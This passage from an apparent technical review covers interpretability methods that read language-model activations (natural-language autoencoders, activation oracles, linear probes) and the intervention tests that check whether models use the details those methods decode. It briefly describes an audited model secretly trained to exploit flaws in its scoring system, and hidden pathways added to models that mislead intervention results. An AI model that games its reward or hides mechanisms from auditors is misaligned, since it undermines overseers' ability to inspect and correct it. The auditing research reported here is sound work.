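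The probe in this test was a ridge regression that predicted the whole conversation's sentence embedding, a vector that summarizes a text's meaning. It then ranked the accounts by how close their embeddings were to the prediction. A summary vector might be too coarse to separate such similar accounts, so Denamganaï repeated the test with the conversation's exact embedding in place of the predicted one. The gain rose to 80.8 percent with the original wording and 59.7 percent with the rewording. These are the most that a perfect prediction could have achieved, and the probe reached about 21 percent of the first figure and 8 percent of the second.

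The check rules out the embedding as the main problem, but the probe could still be the main problem. It took 3,584 activation values as input and was trained on only 700 conversations, so a probe trained on far more data might do better. The activation also came from two tokens before the end of the conversation, so many of the altered details could have been hundreds of tokens earlier.

These results don't show that the activation limits the explanations. On the reworded accounts, the language model improved more with the explanation than the probe did with the activation (12.5 against 4.9 percent), though the difference could be chance. By the data-processing inequality, the activation holds at least as much information about the conversation as the explanation does, so the probe's score was not a useful ceiling on what can be read from the activation.

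Explanations of Gemma-3-12B were about twice as informative as those of Qwen, with gains of 26 and 25 percent. A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the poor results. On Qwen's explanations, the reconstructor from the Gemma NLA did about as well against the rivals as the one trained with Qwen's verbalizer. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor beat Qwen's by 12 percentage points, but only with the original wording.

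### Concepts that Activation Oracles fail to report

An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Unlike a verbalizer, it learns from questions with known answers. Denamganaï tried one on Gemma, replacing the NLA's explanation with the oracle's response to "Describe this text." The gain was 19 percent. The oracle wasn't trained on that request or on the layer tested, so it might do better in ordinary use.

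In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the model it will read can make it less accurate, though one would expect it to help. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which the model has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gives hints without saying it. They trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy, and one on those of the original model. On copies trained only on the game, the original model's oracle named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word did so 71 percent of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same secret word did so 35 percent of the time.

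These blind spots were specific to one word. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. An oracle's training activations all came from a model with the same secret word, whatever the question, so the oracle may have learned to ignore that word.

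The word was in the activations, since another oracle could name it, and it also seems to have reached the oracle that failed to report it. When the activations came from hints, linear probes on these oracles' internal states usually identified the secret word with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent by chance. But when Bersia and Gaintseva applied the logit lens to the "leaf" oracle's last layers, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 for the original model's oracle. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, so the failure probably arises on the way to the output.

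The probe results are weakened by an overlap in the data. Activations from the same fine-tuned copy occurred in both the training and test sets, so a probe could have identified the copy instead of the word. Probes on the copies' own activations were still at least 98 percent accurate on prompts unrelated to the game, such as arithmetic, as one would expect if they were identifying the copies. However, probes trained on one version of a copy also worked on other versions, which suggests that the activations encode the word itself. The comparison between oracles doesn't depend on the probe results, and it is enough to show that an oracle can fail to report a detail that is plainly available in the activations.

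### Training makes explanations both more informative and less reliable

More training did not reduce verbalizers' errors in two studies, which suggests that insufficient training was not the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the rate of false claims to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, but it stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose with more training.

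Their explanations became more informative at the same time. To measure this, Lek and colleagues used 658 pairs of closely related texts with different answers to the same question, like the sentences in which Alice or Bob lends the book. A language model answers from an explanation, and the score is

$$\log \frac{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{matching explanation})}{p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{explanation of the other text})} .$$

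An explanation that conveys only the gist scores zero, because it fits both texts equally well. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 within the first few hundred training steps. At the later scores, the right explanation typically made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong explanation did. So the verbalizers were extracting real details from single activations, even as they made up more of the other details.

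Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and an index of confabulation. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the index also counts writing defects and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate. Their result may differ from Anthropic's flat rate because they used much smaller models or a stricter definition of a bad claim.

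They trace part of the problem to the reward. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, the lowest average squared error that a reconstructor can reach from an explanation $z$ is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - u \rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \rVert .$$

The verbalizer's reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit its explanation. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to "left or right" gives one bit of information, but the average is still zero, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it. A guess of one direction is rewarded when it is correct, so this training may favor specific guesses over accurate but partial answers.

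Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. "Left or right" now helps, because it rules out candidates that the noisy copy leaves open. On Qwen, 72 percent of Flow-NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 84 percent for an NLA they trained in the usual way. On Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 61 and 78 percent. The explanations remained about as useful. Both methods read activations from the same layer of the same model, so missing detail in the activation can't be what forces the verbalizer to make the extra false claims.

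### Details that come from the reader's own knowledge

Text readers can also make an activation look more detailed than it is. Li and colleagues (2025) found that many tests of these readers can be solved without the model's activations, and that the descriptions can reflect what the reader learned in training. For example, if a passage names a band and its singer but the activation encodes only the band, the reader can still name the singer correctly because it learned that fact in training.

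One of Anthropic's own successes has this ambiguity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that its developers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, using data that included documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, although the NLA's own training texts never mentioned it. But the NLA started as a copy of the model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the study. The activation may have encoded only something like "known flaws in the scoring", and the verbalizer may have added the study's name. The activation must have contributed something, because NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention the scoring flaws as a general phenomenon. The source of the name hardly matters to someone auditing the model, but it matters a great deal for measuring what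 one vector holds.

Lek and colleagues guard against this with paired texts, since general knowledge doesn't reveal whether Alice or Bob lent the book. Denamganaï's second experiment shows that questions with well-known answers need more care. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, sometimes after a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option D. If the model answers B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the answer. In a control prompt, the professor favors B, and the model answers B, as it would have without the hint. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted letter, so a reader has to use the activation or its explanation to tell whether the hint changed the answer.

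Readers who know the right answers can use a shortcut that requires no information about the model. The hints that changed the model's answer all pointed to wrong options, while the control hints pointed to the model's own choice, which was usually correct. Calling the hint decisive whenever it is wrong therefore gives a gain of 57 percent. The shuffled-evidence floor doesn't account for this, because shuffling removes the question too. For this reason, Denamganaï also scored the subset of cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option, where the shortcut doesn't help.

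None of the lineup readers that used the explanation or the activation gained more than 8 percent, with or without the restriction, and the explanations never mentioned the hint. Only a linear probe trained specifically to separate the two kinds of prompt found the information in the activation, which showed that the released NLA's explanations had left it out.

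## Intervention tests of whether the model uses decodable detail

Even if a probe can read the name Mia from an activation, later layers may not use the name, because their weights may not respond to the directions the probe uses. To test whether they do, researchers change the activation, run the remaining layers and measure how the model's output changes.

Researchers can remove the directions that encode a detail, replace the activation with one from another input, as in the lookback experiment, or push it toward a different value. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal tests whether the model needs the information, and replacement tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior.

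### Amnesic probing

The best-known removal test is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which removed grammatical properties from BERT's final-layer vectors and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. Its removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, deletes the directions that probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do no better than guessing the most common label.

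Linear probes identified the starts and ends of phrases with 85 and 83 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for guessing. Removing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0 percent to 94.2 and 94.3. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7. Probes could read both kinds of information, but BERT seemed to use only parts of speech at this point in the network.

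In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

They also report that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt the model's performance. This evidence is limited because it covers six properties and uses raw accuracy, without correcting for guessing. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy, 93.5 percent, but always guessing the most common label would score 86.1 percent. Correcting all six accuracies for guessing raises the rank correlation from about −0.1 to 0.6, though with only six properties this could still be chance.

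### What else a removal takes away

INLP can delete much more than the property it targets. For dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, it removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional vectors.

A small example shows how this happens. Let $h = (z+n,\; n)$, where $z$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated information that the model needs. The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. Deleting that direction leaves $(n + z/2,\; n + z/2)$, which still contains a trace of $z$. INLP therefore trains a second probe and deletes $(1,1)$ as well, which removes both $z$ and $n$. But $z$ affects only the first number. Deleting the direction $(1,0)$, which separates the average activations for different values of $z$, leaves $(0, n)$, so it removes $z$ and preserves $n$.

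*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with this kind of averaging and with LEACE, which provably removes all linearly readable information about a property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent. Before any removal, it was 94.1%.

| Property removed | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
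|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the first two rows, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results give no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The LEACE results do give evidence of this, but with LEACE, removing dependency labels causes a loss of 7 percentage points instead of the original 87.

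A removal or push can also have no effect because the probe found the wrong direction. In the example, the probe's direction is not the direction along which $z$ changes the activation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies this problem with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had found directions that change the model's answer in this case, so a probe direction that doesn't change it is the wrong one. The paper attributes these failures to fitting probes without a penalty on large weights.

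Tiwari, Davis and colleagues also found, in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that a truthfulness probe's direction did not reliably identify the features that drive the model's behavior. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could often read a concept's parent category from Qwen3 14B, but the directions they used only weakly affected the model's word predictions.

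### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) tests models small enough that the requirements of a correct solution are known. The models have two layers with one attention head each and learn to close nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

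Linear probes explained 71 to 89 percent of the variance in nesting depth in the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions in those versions had no effect on accuracy, and neither did removing two directions that encode the distance between brackets. Removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked a single attention link, from the closing position to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

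Distance is a poor example of decodable content because its probe had an $R^2$ of −0.17 even on familiar data, which is worse than always predicting the average. The depth result is more convincing, but its strength depends on where the directions were removed. The probes read the output of the last layer. If Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions there, attention had already found the matching bracket and the model no longer needed depth.

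An experiment in their appendix supports this reading. They removed probe directions from the query and key vectors, which together determine how much attention each position receives. With eight dimensions removed, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78, from nearly 1. "Decodable but unused" is therefore too strong a description, since the model seems to use some of this information to find the bracket and can do without it afterwards.

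### Correct values behind wrong answers

When Qwen2.5-3B chose wrongly, the final-layer probe of Karim and colleagues found the right word 73.9 percent of the time with 256 filler tokens and 39.0 percent with 512. In a harder task, where one key receives several values and the model has to give the first, the probe found the right answer behind 35.4 and 12.4 percent of wrong choices at those lengths. Chance was about 2 percent in all cases.

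Karim and colleagues also copied the outputs of single components from runs with easier filler into runs that failed. Outputs from several late attention layers moved the model toward the right answer, while outputs from the last feed-forward layer moved it away. They conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer. But the copied outputs came from runs where the model should answer correctly, so the harm may come only from combining one run's outputs with another run.

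With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. But the repetition puts the word back into the text near the question, so the result does not show that the model could have used the copy that the probe found.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested that more directly. Their prompts pair names with tasks, add distracting tokens and ask for one person's task. When the probe and the model disagree, they push the activation toward the probe's choice:

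$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}} \rVert} .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{probe}}$ is the average activation for the task the probe chose, $\mu_{\text{model}}$ is the average for the task the model chose, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The push raised accuracy on all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average. Pushes of the same length in random directions corrected only 2 to 18 percent of errors. The method also turned 3 to 36 percent of correct answers into errors, depending on the model.

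Later layers evidently respond to these directions. But the added vector is half as long as the activation, so its effect doesn't show that the much weaker signal already there had any influence. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even adding a vector toward the true answer corrected only 18 percent of errors.

### Probes, answers and pushes over training

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran the same kind of test on versions of Pythia-1.4B saved at different points in training. Each prompt had six pairs. The last three columns, which come from a separate set of errors, show the share repaired by a push toward the true answer, toward the probe's choice or in a random direction.

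| Training step | Model correct | Probe correct when model is wrong | True answer | Probe's choice | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 23% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 20% | 23% | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 143,000 | 32% | 83% | 89% | 64% | 8% |

By step 8,000, the model already responded to a push toward the true answer, but the probe rarely identified that answer. Most of the later improvement therefore probably comes from the probe choosing better answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha are more cautious, because their saved results don't record whether the probe was right on each repaired error. Across all questions, pushes toward the probe's choice lowered accuracy from 25.5 to 23.8 percent at step 8,000 and raised it from 32.3 to 75.3 percent at the end.

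A model can answer wrongly even when both its final activation and its output scores contain the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's scores for answers 0 and 1 be $0$ and $Z-2$. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the model is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1, while a probe on the activation can be right every time. But the second score is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1, so the scores also contain the right answer, and the error arises only when the model picks the higher score.

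To show that information is lost between the activation and the scores, a decoder that reads the activation would have to beat one that reads the scores. On 193 errors from the end of training, the activation decoder was right 14.0 percent of the time and the score decoder 18.1 percent, with no detectable difference in their average loss. Guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7 percent of the time. The decoders had about 20 training examples per task and were tested on unfamiliar wording, so the experiment was too weak to detect lost information even if there was any.

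### Content that training made readable

In these experiments, the model needed the value to answer. The RECAP method trains a model to keep chosen words readable but does not require the model to use them. Dingeto reports that patching the activation changed the model's behavior by only about 0.003, and concludes that readable content can be inert.

Dingeto gives neither the unit of the 0.003 nor the procedure behind it, so it is hard to judge how large the effect is. Most next words don't depend on whether some common word occurred in the last 64 tokens, and an average over all predictions would hide the few that do. Applying the same patch to a model without RECAP would be a useful comparison.

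The model may also have used the words without relying on the patched vector, because attention can still read them at their original positions. A small effect therefore shows only that the model does not depend on the copy in that vector.

### Backup routes

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, a later layer appears to take over its function.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Backup heads responded more strongly as more of the heads that normally supply the name were disabled. Freezing eight of those backups at their original outputs lowered the right name's lead by 0.90 points, so their response had been helping the model favor that name.

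*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some apparent repair to heads that already oppose the disabled component in the intact model. If one component adds 3 to the right answer's score and another subtracts 2 in response, disabling the first lowers the score by only 1, even though no backup component has become active.

Models from different training runs can also pass the same information through different layers. Sharma and colleagues trained four small models to match verbs to their subjects. Blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced three of them to chance performance. The fourth also passed the information through the first layer, and failed only when they blocked the link in both layers.

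### Effects that normal inputs never produce

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, by creating activations unlike any the model normally produces. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both inside it, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the center and therefore outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that exhaustively swapping coordinates must eventually produce such points, and finds that several common methods produce them in practice.

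Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, show that intervention results can be misleading. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes later layers outside their normal range. Liu and Chen then searched for directions whose replacement would change the model's choice of "he" or "she". With three of their four pathway designs, 81 to 100 percent of the successful replacements worked mostly through the added pathways.

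This seems much rarer in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one deliberately difficult search in Qwen2.5-7B, which had to avoid the directions the model normally uses, about 30 percent did. The check can miss pathways whose neurons each stay within their normal range, so these figures may be too low.

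This problem is most likely when an intervention moves an activation a long way or along an optimized direction. Copying a whole activation from another real input is safer because the model produced that vector, though it may still not match the other activations in the run.

### Detail that the model looks up later

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information. This holds at most for the vector the probe reads, and only if no stronger decoder would succeed. The model may still use the detail by reading it from another position.

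In the lookback experiment, the vector at the end of the prompt carried a pointer to the drink until the model retrieved the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues also found that the vector at the drink's own position holds an address, a label such as "first drink", which attention matches with this pointer. Swapping these labels between the drinks' positions in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer with the other drink. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar last step, in which a pointer reaches the final position and the model uses it to retrieve the right entity.

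The wrong-answer experiment fits this pattern. On the errors where Karim and colleagues' final-layer probe usually found the right word, a probe at layer 18, halfway through the model, found it only 8.3 percent of the time. Someone who had probed only layer 18 could easily have concluded that the model had lost the word, even though it was in the prompt.

Suppose a story mentions Mia at position 5, and the model needs her name at position 400 to predict the next word. The model has 28 layers, and "Mia" is a single token that occurs only once. A probe at position 400 finds no trace of the name at layer 20. How much more a researcher would have to check depends on the claim:

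| Claim | Read points to cover |
|---|---|
| This vector lacks the name | Position 400, layer 20 |
| Position 400 has not retrieved the name at any layer | Position 400, every layer |
| Layers 21 to 28 can't retrieve the name for this prediction | Positions 5 to 400 at layer 20, read together |
| The model can't retrieve the name for any later word | Positions 5 to 400 at every layer, including the embeddings |

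The third claim needs evidence about 396 vectors. Layers 21 to 28 compute everything from the layer 20 vectors, and the vectors at positions 1 to 4 cannot depend on a name that comes after them. If the other 396 contain no information about the name, it can't affect this prediction. Probing them one at a time would not be enough, because two vectors can jointly hold a detail that neither holds alone, like the two bits in the exclusive-or example. Each probe would also have to be strong enough to detect forms of the information that a linear probe misses.

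The fourth claim fails because the model starts again at the first layer when it processes position 401, and attention there can read the embedding of "Mia" at position 5. As long as attention can reach position 5, no probe result at later positions can show that "the model has lost this detail", although the model may still fail to retrieve it.

An intervention can test retrieval directly. A researcher changes "Mia" to "Leo" at position 5 and compares the model's predictions at position 400. If the predictions differ, the name affected the output, regardless of what the probe found at layer 20. Copying vectors between the two versions, one layer at a time, then shows where retrieval happens. If copying the vector at position 5 changes the prediction at layers up to 22, and copying the vector at position 400 changes it only from layer 24 onward, the model retrieved the name between those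 layers.
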